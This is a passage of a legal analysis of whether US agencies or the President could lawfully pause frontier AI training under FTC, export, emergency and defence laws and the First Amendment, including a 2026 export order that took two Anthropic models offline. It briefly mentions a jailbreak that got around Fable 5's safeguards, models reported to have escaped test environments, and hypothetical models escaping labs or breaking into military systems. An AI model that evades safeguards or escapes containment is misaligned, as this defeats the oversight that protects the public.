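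A court can strike down an FTC rule because the agency skipped a procedural step. In July 2025, the Eighth Circuit struck down the FTC's "click-to-cancel" rule, which would have made subscriptions as easy to end as to start. The FTC had first estimated that the rule's annual effect on the economy would be below $100 million, so it did not publish the preliminary analysis required for larger rules. When an administrative judge found that the effect would be larger, the FTC still did not publish it. The court threw out the whole rule a few days before most of it would have taken effect. A training freeze would also require this analysis, since a single training run can cost more than $100 million.

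The FTC tried to avoid this procedure in its April 2024 rule banning nearly all non-compete agreements, which stop workers from joining or starting a rival business. The rule would have affected about 30 million workers. The FTC called the agreements an "unfair method of competition", a separate offence in Section 5, rather than an unfair practice under Section 18. It relied on a line in Section 6(g) that lets it make rules to carry out the Act.

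In *Ryan LLC v. FTC* (2024), Ada Brown, a federal judge in Texas, set the rule aside before it took effect. She held that Section 6(g) allows the FTC to make rules about its own procedures but not to ban business practices. She also found the rule arbitrary, because the FTC had imposed a nearly total ban without good evidence for one so broad and had not properly considered narrower options. A judge in Pennsylvania had found that the FTC probably had the power, while a judge in Florida, citing the major questions doctrine, had found that it probably did not. The FTC dropped its appeal in *Ryan* in September 2025, so no appeals court resolved the disagreement.

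Brown's first ground would not defeat a training freeze adopted under Section 18, because Congress clearly gave the FTC power to make binding rules under that section. Her second ground would still be a serious problem. A freeze on every run above 10^26 FLOP would treat careful and reckless developers alike, and would stop harmless models along with one that could attack banks. The FTC would have to explain why containment standards or testing would not be enough. It would also have to prove that such training causes or is likely to cause consumer injury. This would be hard to prove even for one model, and the rule would cover models that developers had not yet designed.

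### Who controls the FTC now?

Even a strong legal case would need commissioners willing to bring it, and the present FTC has taken a narrow view of unfairness in AI. Rytr sold a writing assistant that could produce detailed customer reviews from a few words. In 2024 the FTC alleged that offering this feature was unfair because subscribers could fill the internet with fake reviews, and Rytr agreed to stop offering it. The two Republican commissioners dissented. In December 2025, under Republican control, the FTC cancelled the order, concluding that the complaint had not shown a violation and that the order unjustifiably burdened AI innovation. If selling a tool that could write fake reviews is not unfair, training a model that nobody can use yet is even less likely to count as unfair. A later FTC could return to the broader view, but a developer would cite the Rytr decision against it.

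The President now directly controls who those commissioners are. In March 2025, Trump fired the FTC's two Democrats, although the FTC Act allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that this limit was unconstitutional. According to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026), the decision leaves almost nothing of *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), which had upheld the limit.

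*Slaughter* makes an FTC pause very unlikely while Trump opposes one, because he can dismiss any commissioner who votes for it. A president who wanted a pause could fire commissioners who opposed it and, with Senate confirmation, appoint ones who supported it. But the FTC would still have to prove that substantial injury was likely, and a court would decide whether it had.

The FTC is nevertheless investigating the developers. On 30 September 2026, it confirmed an inquiry it had opened that summer into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. ABC Audio's *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that a senior official said the agency was looking at possible unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers, and could issue formal demands for information.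 When Keith wrote about the inquiry on 1 October, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation.

Section 6(b) lets the FTC order companies to answer written questions for a study, even if it doesn't suspect anyone of breaking the law. The FTC used this power in 2024 to examine partnerships between AI developers and cloud providers, and in 2025 to ask companies that offer companion chatbots how they monitored for negative effects before and after deployment. It could also ask frontier developers how large their next training runs will be, when they will start, and how the developers prevent models in training from accessing other people's computers. The companies would have to answer, but they could keep training in the meantime.

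The answers might give the FTC the evidence of actual injury that CAIDP's complaint lacked. They might also lead to a settlement in which one developer agreed not to resume a certain kind of training until an outside auditor had checked its containment. Because the developer would have consented, as Rite Aid did to its five-year ban, no court would have to decide whether the FTC could have forced it to stop.

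## Could the President use export, emergency or defence laws?

Several national security laws could let a President make AI training slower or more expensive, especially for a developer with many foreign employees, but they probably would not let a President forbid an American company to train a model in the United States. These laws mostly cover foreigners, foreign trade and military supplies. A President can act under them much faster than through the FTC, and in June 2026 the Trump administration used one of them to force two AI models offline.

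### The order to Anthropic

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos 5 model with added safeguards against hacking. Three days later it received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, telling it to apply for a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He also threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it did not comply, as Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports.

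This was an is-informed letter, a notice telling one company that it needs a licence for specified exports. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can use such a letter to impose a requirement at once, without first asking for public comments. In August 2022 it sent one to Nvidia to restrict sales of certain chips to China and Russia. The letters usually concern chips or chipmaking equipment and particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

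Lutnick cited 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and 15 CFR 744.22(b), a regulation. The statute requires the commerce secretary to control exports of emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and it allows interim controls such as a letter to one company. The regulation lets BIS require a licence for specific exports when there is an "unacceptable risk" that they will reach military intelligence services in China, Russia or certain other countries.

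The order allowed Americans to keep using both models, but it covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including some of Anthropic's own employees. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it turned both models off for every customer, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

Officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, in Fable 5. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, claimed that the jailbreak could help make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find.

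On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the new letter. Four days later, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new BIS evaluation of the risk that they would be diverted, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. By then, Anthropic had updated the software that blocks dangerous requests, and a customer with employees in Canada had sued to overturn the order.

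### Had Anthropic exported anything?

Anthropic's customers use its models over the internet, so a customer in Canada who sends a prompt receives an answer but not the weights. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised companies that remote access to software is not an export if the provider does not hand over the underlying technology or source code, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. That suggests many members thought BIS did not already have it.

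The government could reply that access gives away some of the technology. A foreign laboratory can send a model an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. The Harvard Law Review blog essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this with the rules for ordinary software. Under those rules, a company in the United States does not export software when it gives a foreign colleague object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from object code to the source code, but BIS does not treat that possibility as enough to make sharing the code an export. Distillation is also slow and imperfect, so it is hard to see why it should be treated differently.

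Rozenshtein, a law professor, raises a better argument for the government. The export regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and some hacking tools are controlled items. If Fable wrote working attack code for a user in another country, the answer could be controlled technology, and Anthropic would clearly have sent it abroad. But Lutnick restricted the whole model, and nearly all of its answers are harmless. To defend the restriction, he would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers.

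Neither provision supports the order's worldwide scope well, either. The Bureau of Industry and Security's regulation requires no consultation with other departments, but it concerns military intelligence in named countries and allows a licence requirement only for "specific exports". A requirement covering all access by all foreigners is hard to describe as specific. Section 4817 has no list of countries, but it applies to technologies that the government has identified through a process involving several departments and a period for public comment.

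Lutnick does not seem to have used that process. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. His answer fits the regulation but is hard to reconcile with the statute. Two Democratic and two Republican members had asked about this in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from the office of Rep. Liccardo. The department could point out that in 2018 it asked for public comments on AI as a possible emerging technology, but that notice imposed no controls.

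The government had a reasonable explanation for applying the order to friendly countries. A Russian intelligence officer might sign up for Fable through a front company in Canada, so a ban limited to Russia would achieve little. Kessler testified that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks, and that another part of the Commerce Department does the technical assessments. The law firm Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government's concern a factual basis.

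Judges often defer to the executive branch on dangers to national security, but after *Loper Bright* they would be less willing to do so on the meaning of "export". The order was probably unlawful insofar as it stopped ordinary users from sending prompts. It would have been much easier to defend if it had applied only to people who could obtain the weights.

### Does export law cover training at home?

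Suppose Lutnick had told Anthropic to stop training its next model. Even if access to a finished model is an export, a company that trains on its own chips in Ohio with American staff has not given anything to a foreigner. Section 4817 covers exports, re-exports and "in-country transfers". The export regulations define an in-country transfer as a change of user or purpose within a foreign country, so the term does not cover a transfer between two American companies within the United States.

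The Act contains one power that does not depend on an export. It lets the government control Americans' activities connected with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, missiles, foreign military intelligence services and a few similar matters, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS's) *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021). BIS regulations require a licence for "support" of those activities. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* notes that this includes any service that a person knows "may assist or benefit" those activities, and that BIS can also send is-informed letters under this power.

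If early tests on a half-trained model suggested that it would be able to design a biological weapon, BIS might write to the developer, arguing that further training would support the development of such weapons. This is probably the best argument for stopping a domestic training run under export law, but it is still weak. Supporting a weapons programme normally means helping someone who is trying to make a weapon, and the developer is building a general-purpose product. By BIS's reasoning, a university might need a licence to teach organic chemistry. A judge would probably want a clearer statement from Congress before reading "support" so broadly.

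The argument would be stronger if the developer were training a specialised biology model for a customer it knew had ties to a foreign weapons programme. BIS could then stop that work without claiming power over frontier training in general.

### Licences for foreign employees

BIS could slow a training run more easily by restricting who works on it. Under the deemed-export rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is treated as exporting it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. People with green cards do not count as foreign persons. A company might therefore need a licence to show controlled code to an Indian engineer on a work visa, but not to show it to an American colleague.

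The objection about remote access would not help a developer here, because its engineers work directly with the weights, which Rozenshtein considers the cleanest fit for export controls. BIS could also restrict the developer's secret training methods and source code, which the engineers need before any weights exist. A rule from the last days of the Biden administration put the weights of some advanced models on the control list. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and has not enforced it.

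Suppose 200 people work on a training run and 60 of them are foreign persons. Commerce must ordinarily decide a licence application, or refer it to the President, within 90 days, which is as long as the whole training run in the earlier example. Under the regulation that Lutnick cited, BIS would also start from a presumption of refusal. The company could postpone the run, or it could move the 60 people to other projects and lawfully begin the next day with the remaining 140.

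The delay to a developer would depend on the nationality of its staff rather than the danger of its model. A reckless company that employed only Americans could carry on as before, while a careful one might lose some of the researchers who were trying to make its model safe. Rozenshtein also pointed out this loss in June. Commerce may have recognised the problem, since it exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the Mythos 5 restriction after two weeks.

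BIS also could not use this power to restrict published methods, because the regulations generally exclude published technology and software. A developer could still let its foreign engineers use techniques from academic papers, although its most valuable methods are likely to be secret.

### What if the President declared an emergency?

IEEPA, the emergency law at issue in *Learning Resources*, lets the President block or prohibit many transactions, but does not authorise tariffs. The President can use it only when the threat comes "in whole or in substantial part" from outside the United States and the transaction or property involves a foreign country or national.

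Chinese attempts to steal the weights of American models would be a foreign threat. A President could argue that the safest response is to stop developers from producing weights worth stealing. Courts rarely question whether an emergency is real, so this argument might satisfy the first condition. An American model that escaped from its laboratory would be a much weaker basis for an emergency under IEEPA, because the danger would have started in the United States.

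The President would then have to find a foreign interest in the training run. The chips may come from Taiwan, but the manufacturer has no interest in them after the developer buys them. The government would have a better case if the developer rented its chips from a foreign-owned data centre company, because IEEPA covers the "use" of property in which a foreign national has "any interest". Courts have sometimes read these words broadly. In *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002), the Seventh Circuit let the government freeze the assets of an Illinois charity because the people who would benefit from its money were foreigners.

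Even on that reading, a ban would apply only to some developers. The company could move its run to an American-owned site. The government might then cite the company's foreign shareholders, but if one were enough, IEEPA would give the President control over almost every large company in the country. A court would probably reject such a broad claim, perhaps under the major questions doctrine.

The President has a much stronger legal case for restricting training when foreigners are doing it. In January 2024, the Commerce Department relied partly on IEEPA to propose that American cloud companies check the identity of foreign customers and report any who might be training powerful models for use in cyberattacks. *Existing Authorities* describes the proposal as a way to keep foreign developers from renting computing power they could not buy. The President could probably go further and ban American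 cloud companies from letting certain Chinese firms train models on their chips.

Developers would also cite IEEPA's exemption for "information or informational materials", which Congress added in 1988 to protect the exchange of books, films and similar materials. Federal judges in Washington, D.C. and Pennsylvania relied on it in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. It is unclear whether the exemption covers model weights. Because it protects imports and exports, it would help a company exporting a model more than one training a model in the United States.

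This exemption also limits section 4817, the export provision that Lutnick cited, although the Harvard Law Review essay treats it as a limit that export law lacks. The secretary may not use section 4817 to control technology "described in section 1702(b)", the part of IEEPA that contains the exemption. If a model or its output is informational material, the order to Anthropic would therefore have had another defect, but the government could still have relied on the military intelligence regulation.

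Another emergency law, section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934, lets the President close radio stations and certain electronic devices during a war or national emergency. The devices must emit electromagnetic radiation within a specified range and be "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". *Existing Authorities* suggests that this definition could arguably include the computers in a data centre, but that the power is unlikely to be used for AI. Congress was worried about enemy aircraft following radio signals to American cities, so a judge would probably be reluctant to apply the section to a data centre.

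### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to help the government obtain supplies for the Korean War. Congress has since widened the Act's definition of "national defense" to include emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure, including computer systems. A President could plausibly connect dangerous AI to national defence under that definition, but would find it harder to identify a power in the Act that would stop training.

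Title I lets the President require a company to fill government orders before private ones. Suppose the Defense Department placed a priority order for 32,000 of a cloud company's chips for 90 days. A developer that had planned to use those chips for a run of 10^26 operations would have to wait. But the department would need a genuine use for the chips and would have to pay about $140 million for them, by the earlier estimate. If officials left the chips idle, the developer could argue that the order did nothing to promote national defence.

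The President can also allocate "materials, services, and facilities". *Existing Authorities* describes how the government could use this power to create a partial licensing system, by allocating chips only to companies that met its safety conditions. It calls that an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the Act. One of the few recent uses of the allocation power was in April 2020, when the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it to keep masks and gloves in the country during the pandemic.

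Congress limited this power in section 101(b). The government may not use Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless the President finds that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot be met without seriously disrupting civilian supply. These conditions suit masks in a pandemic, and might fit AI chips if the armed forces could not get enough of them, but they do not fit a plan to stop civilian developers from using chips that the armed forces do not want.

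The Act's history supports the same conclusion. In *Executive Orders on AI* (2025), Mehra argues that the Act's purpose is to ensure the country has essential goods. President Ford used it to speed up the Trans-Alaska Pipeline, and President Trump used it in 2020 to get ventilators. Mehra thinks some Presidents have gone too far, as when Trump used the Act to keep meat-processing plants open and Biden used it to increase supplies of baby formula. But even in those cases the President wanted a company to produce something, whereas a training ban would use the Act to stop production.

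Section 705 would be more useful to a government preparing for a pause, because it lets the President demand information. President Biden appears to have relied on it in his October 2023 order on AI. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department how they were training the largest models, who possessed the weights, how the weights were protected, and what safety tests had found.

Mehra argues that this went beyond the Act, because the information had too little to do with defence production and some of the dangers were speculative. *Existing Authorities* considers the main legal objections weak, although it agrees the order was unusual. BIS had mostly used section 705 to survey an industry at one moment, whereas Biden wanted ongoing reports. No court appears to have ruled on the question before Trump revoked the order. Even while the order was in force, a developer could report a training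 run and then carry it out.

The relevant part of the Act must also still be in force when the President uses it. Congress renewed the Act in 2019 for six years, so Title I and section 705 were due to expire in September 2025. The President could issue an order under either provision in December 2026 only if Congress had extended that provision. Congress has let the Act lapse before, in 1990, and the first President Bush had to imitate some of its provisions by executive order during the Gulf War.

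Section 708 has no such expiry date. It lets companies make voluntary agreements for national defence with the President's approval, and gives them a defence against antitrust suits for keeping to those agreements. *Existing Authorities* suggests that developers could use it to agree on a pause or on how fast to increase the size of their training runs. This could help companies that want to slow down together but fear being sued for colluding. An agreement would not bind a company that refused to join.

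### An order with no statute behind it

If none of these laws authorised a training ban, the President could try to rely on the Constitution alone. Judges would then turn to *Youngstown*, the steel mills case, and especially to Justice Jackson's concurring opinion, which is now the Supreme Court's main guide to presidential power. Jackson distinguished three situations. The President's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action. When Congress has been silent, his power is uncertain and may depend on events. When he acts against the will of Congress, he can rely only on powers that the Constitution gives him and that Congress cannot take away.

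President Truman was in the weakest of these positions. Two statutes, including the original Defense Production Act, let him take property under certain conditions, but his lawyers admitted that he had not met them. In 1947, Congress had also considered letting Presidents seize plants during labour disputes and had decided against it. Truman argued that American soldiers in Korea needed steel and that he was their commander in chief. The Court did not accept that this gave him control over factories at home.

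If a President banned AI training, challengers would have less evidence that Congress opposed the ban, because Congress has not voted down any of the bills that could stop training. Government lawyers could argue that Congress has been silent, and cite *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). In that case the Supreme Court let the President suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran as part of the deal that freed the hostages, although no statute clearly authorised this.

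But in *Dames & Moore*, Congress had accepted similar settlements by earlier Presidents for many years. There is no such history of Presidents stopping companies from doing computations. Developers could also argue that Congress has not been silent, because it limited the powers it granted in its export, emergency and defence laws. If the President ignored IEEPA's requirement of a foreign interest, or the findings required for allocating civilian goods, he would be repeating Truman's mistake. A court would very probably strike down the ban whether it decided that Congress had been silent or that Congress had limited the President's powers.

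An agreement with China would not by itself give the President the power to enforce a moratorium. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the President could not turn an international obligation into binding domestic law when neither the treaty nor Congress had done so. A President who promised China that American developers would stop training would still need a statute, or a treaty that took effect as domestic law, to punish a developer that continued.

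The President could have more power to act for a few hours during an attack. In the *Prize Cases* (1863), the Supreme Court accepted that the President may respond to an attack without waiting for Congress. If a model in training was breaking into the systems that control American missiles, few judges would stop the President from cutting the data centre's connection. But the power to respond to that attack would not justify a six-month ban on developers whose models had played no part in it.

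The President can stop the government's own training. He could order the armed forces and the Energy Department's laboratories not to train models above 10^26 FLOP. He could also tell agencies to buy AI only from companies that accept the same limit. *Existing Authorities* argues that courts would probably uphold safety conditions in federal contracts, because the law on government purchasing requires only that such conditions have a reasonably close connection with economy and efficiency.

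That now looks optimistic for a condition on a company's private work. When Biden required federal contractors to have their workers vaccinated against COVID-19, three federal appeals courts concluded that he had probably exceeded his power under the purchasing law. Requiring a government AI supplier to keep its models secure would be easier to defend than barring it from training any models for its other customers.

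### Does the government already license models?

The Trump administration has denied that it wants a licensing system. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers can give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before its release. The order states that nothing in the section creating this arrangement authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The disclaimer covers the development of models as well as their release, so an official could not use the section to require a permit for training.

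The disclaimer did not stop Lutnick from writing to Anthropic ten days later, because he relied on export law. A developer could cite the disclaimer against an official claiming to act under that section, but it would be of little use against an official relying on a different statute. The President can also revoke or rewrite an executive order at any time.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the arrangement is now voluntary in name only. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, instead of making it generally available as planned. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch. The administration reportedly finished the details of its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish them.

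Officials have sometimes spoken as if they were approving models. Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to GovCon Wire. When a congressman asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

No published rule, however, requires a developer to wait for permission, and OpenAI called its limited release a "short-term step" while it worked with the government on a process for later models. A company may also have its own good reasons to let officials test a model that can find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. But after what happened to Anthropic, a company has to consider the consequences of refusing the government's request. For commercial releases, this is close to licensing, and the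 difference would matter mainly in court.

Export law has not yet become a system for licensing training. The threat of export restrictions works because almost every large developer has foreign users, and losing them overnight would be very expensive. A half-trained model has no users, but officials could still threaten to restrict the company's existing products unless it stopped the run. The developer could argue that the government was using export law for a purpose Congress had not allowed, but it might prefer pausing for a few weeks to keeping its products offline while a judge decided.

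## Would a ban on training violate the First Amendment?

A six-month ban on training runs above 10^26 FLOP would probably survive a First Amendment challenge. The amendment bars Congress from "abridging the freedom of speech", and courts also apply it to presidents and agencies. Judges might decide that training is not speech. If they thought the ban burdened speech, they would probably apply intermediate scrutiny, the easier of the two main tests for such laws, and a well-prepared government could pass it. A ban on models that are too persuasive would be much harder to defend, as would an order that stopped one developer's training because officials disliked its opinions.

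### Is computer code speech?

The Supreme Court has never ruled on this question, so the main precedents come from appeals courts. Two of them concern encryption software, which the government restricted in the 1990s to keep foreign enemies from using codes it could not break.

Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a graduate student at Berkeley, and officials told him he needed an export licence to publish it. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), two of three Ninth Circuit judges sided with him. They held that his source code, the version of a program that people write and read, was expressive because cryptographers use code to explain ideas to one another. They also found that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion. But they added that much software is surely not expressive. Their decision is no longer a precedent because the Ninth Circuit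 withdrew it to rehear the case with more judges. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing took place.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000) carries more weight. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption code on his course website to show how computers work, according to a Harvard Law Review note, *Sixth Circuit Classifies Computer Source Code as Protected Speech* (2001). Chief Judge Boyce Martin wrote for the Sixth Circuit that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. He also wrote that national security can outweigh this protection and that courts should consider what the code does when it runs. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were valid. Its holding on source code binds federal trial judges in Ohio, where the company in the earlier example has a data centre.

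In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld an injunction that film studios had won against Eric Corley's magazine for posting a program that removed the copy protection from DVDs. The court agreed that code can be speech even though it also makes a machine do something. It upheld the injunction because the injunction targeted what the program did to DVDs, not the information it conveyed to readers. The decision binds federal trial judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont.

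Bernstein, Junger and Corley all wanted to show their code to other people, which a training ban would not prevent. The company in Ohio could publish its training code, but it could not run the code on 32,000 chips for 90 days. None of the three decisions establishes a right to run a program.

### Is training speech?

Developers would argue that if a model's answers are speech, the First Amendment also protects the training needed to produce them. In *ACLU v. Alvarez* (2012), the Seventh Circuit held that Illinois probably could not use its eavesdropping law against people who openly recorded police officers in public. The court reasoned that the right to publish a recording would mean little if the state could forbid anyone to make one. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), a case about violent video games, the Supreme Court also treated the creation of speech like its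 distribution.

Opponents of a ban could also argue that training involves expressive choices. A developer chooses which texts to use and rewards the answers it prefers, and this strongly influences how the finished model discusses abortion or religion. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that social media platforms express themselves when they select and arrange other people's posts. But Justice Barrett, concurring, wondered whether this would still be true if a platform left the choices to an AI system.

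The government would reply that a training run sends no message to anybody, because it produces a list of numbers that no person can read. Mark and Scher accept much of this argument, but they distinguish between the algorithms used in training and the resulting weights. They think the First Amendment likely protects the algorithms, because engineers write, discuss and teach them, but likely does not protect the weights, because these instruct a machine and do not convey ideas between people. They compare a model to a skyscraper, whose plans communicate ideas between architects and engineers, although nobody has a free-speech right to a particular lift shaft.

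On whether the First Amendment protects model weights, Mark and Scher rely partly on *Bernstein*, which they read as denying protection to object code. *Bernstein* is weak support because its holding concerned source code and the opinion is no longer binding. *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000), which they also discuss, would be more useful to the government. Vartuli's company sold a program that issued buy and sell instructions for currency futures, and customers were supposed to follow them without thinking. The Second Circuit held that the First Amendment did not protect these instructions because they worked mechanically, like commands to a machine.

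A law against recording songs would plainly restrict speech even though nobody can read the numbers in a music file, so the fact that nobody can read a model's weights should not decide the matter. But a music file contains a particular song, whereas a model's weights contain no particular message until somebody asks the model a question. Mark and Scher's analysis is tentative. The institute that supervised the project calls the work a starting point "rather than the final word" in Mark's summary, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025).

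The comparison with music depends on whether a model's answers are speech, which scholars dispute. Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar, argues that the law should protect the answers for the sake of their readers. He cites *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court based its decision on the rights of the American readers, not those of the foreign authors. Volokh adds that courts also protect the words of dead people.

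Peter Salib, a law professor, takes the opposite view in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*. He argues that a model's answers are not the speech of any human being. The developer is not communicating them, because the system can produce almost any text and the developer does not know what it will produce. A user who asks a question does not normally say the answer either. Mark and Scher take a middle position. They would protect a model's text as the amplified speech of the person using the model, but they doubt that courts will give the model any rights of its own.

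One federal judge in Florida has so far left open whether a chatbot's output is speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother blamed a chatbot for her 14-year-old son's suicide, and the company asked the court to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds. The judge refused, saying she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech.

Even if Volokh's argument is right, it might help developers only modestly. *Lamont* concerned pamphlets that had already been printed and mailed. A training pause would leave readers with every existing model and would only delay their access to answers from models that have not been built yet.

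### Which test would a court apply?

The Supreme Court set out the usual test for conduct that has an expressive element in *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). A law restricting such conduct is valid if it is within the government's powers, furthers an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and restricts expression no more than that interest requires. O'Brien had burned his draft card to protest against the Vietnam War. The Court upheld his conviction because the government needed people to keep their cards in order to run the draft, whatever they thought of the war.

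If training has no expressive element, a court might not apply any First Amendment test. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), New York officials wanted to close an adult bookstore for a year because customers were using it for prostitution. The owners argued that closing a bookstore restricts speech. The Supreme Court rejected that argument 6–3 because the officials were responding to prostitution and the same law applied to other kinds of business. It said the First Amendment would matter if the conduct were significantly expressive, or if a law inevitably singled out people engaged in expression.

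Developers would argue that a training ban singles out people engaged in expression, because the companies that can afford to train frontier models mostly build systems that produce language. They could cite *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), where the Supreme Court struck down a tax on paper and ink that fell mainly on a few large newspapers. The government could reply that a ban based on a compute threshold would also cover models that forecast the weather or predict the shapes of proteins.

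The Supreme Court left this dispute open in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). Congress had required ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, to sell the app or lose the American app stores and hosting services it depended on. The justices said they had no clear method for judging laws that regulate non-expressive activity but mainly burden people who speak. So they assumed that the First Amendment applied, used intermediate scrutiny, and unanimously upheld the law. A judge could take the same approach to a training ban, without deciding whether a model's weights are speech.

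*Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) is the best Supreme Court case for developers. Vermont had barred pharmacies from selling records of what each doctor prescribed for use in marketing, and had barred drug companies from using them that way without the doctor's consent. Researchers could still buy the same records. The state argued that it was only regulating data, but the Court struck the law down 6–3, noting that creating information is speech. Developers would quote that line, since training creates something new out of data. But the Court objected mainly to the way Vermont's law disfavoured one kind of message and one group of speakers, which a compute threshold doesn't do.

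The Ninth Circuit may soon say more about regulating training. California requires AI companies to disclose what they use to train their models, and Elon Musk's xAI is appealing a judge's refusal to block the law. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports the state's argument that the law advances "an important governmental interest", a phrase from the intermediate scrutiny test. The case may not clarify much about whether a pause would be constitutional, because a company that discloses its data can carry on training.

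### Would a six-month pause pass intermediate scrutiny?

The federal government's power to impose a pause by statute is fairly secure under the Commerce Clause. Its interest in doing so is also important, since Mark and Scher point out that courts have accepted much smaller interests, such as saving energy. But the government has to show that the danger is real. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), a case about cable television, a plurality of the Supreme Court said that the government must show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural", and that the law will reduce them in a direct and material way.

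In 2023 the government would have had mainly theoretical arguments. By December 2026 it could point to the attack on Hugging Face, to models that had escaped from their test environments, and to developers who had paused training themselves because they thought the risk was serious enough. The government would not need to prove that a particular model would cause a catastrophe. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Court let Congress forbid Americans to train designated terrorist groups even in peaceful uses of the law, although nobody had shown that this training would lead to any specific attack. In *TikTok*, the Court accepted the government's prediction about how China might use Americans' data.

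Next, the government's interest must be unrelated to the suppression of expression. Stopping a model from breaking into computers easily qualifies. If a pause's sponsors said they wanted to prevent AI from spreading bad political ideas, developers would quote them in court. The Supreme Court said in *O'Brien* that courts usually won't strike down an otherwise valid law because some legislators had bad motives, but a court would still want to know which interest the government was defending.

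It is harder to say whether a pause would reduce the danger. Delaying a training run by six months does not make it safer unless someone uses the time. Congress could address this by explaining what it expected to happen during the pause. For example, inspectors might develop tests for dangerous abilities, or developers might repair the environments in which they test their models.

Finally, the pause must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The government does not have to choose the mildest measure, but it cannot ignore milder ones. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a Massachusetts law that kept people 35 feet away from the entrances of abortion clinics. The law was content-neutral, but the state had not seriously tried less restrictive methods, such as prosecuting people who blocked the doors. Developers would similarly ask why Congress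 had not tried containment rules before stopping careful and careless companies alike. Congress would need evidence that such rules had failed, or that officials could not yet tell which companies were careful.

A pause would leave a lot of speech alone, which would help the government's case. People could still use every existing model and publish whatever they liked about AI. Developers could also keep training models just under the threshold, so a company that claimed an urgent need to express itself through a model could still do so. This argument would weaken over time, because a model that is nearly as good as today's best may be badly outdated in five years. That is another reason for Congress to set a deadline.

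### How drafting changes the result

A compute threshold is content-neutral, because an official can apply it without knowing what the model will say. If Congress instead banned the training of any model "able to persuade or deceive people", a judge could well decide that the ban targets speech because of its message, since persuasion works through what someone says and its effect on the audience. The judge would then apply strict scrutiny, under which the government must prove that a law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The ban would be hard to call narrowly tailored, because it would cover a model that persuades people to stop smoking as well as one that persuades them to join a cult.

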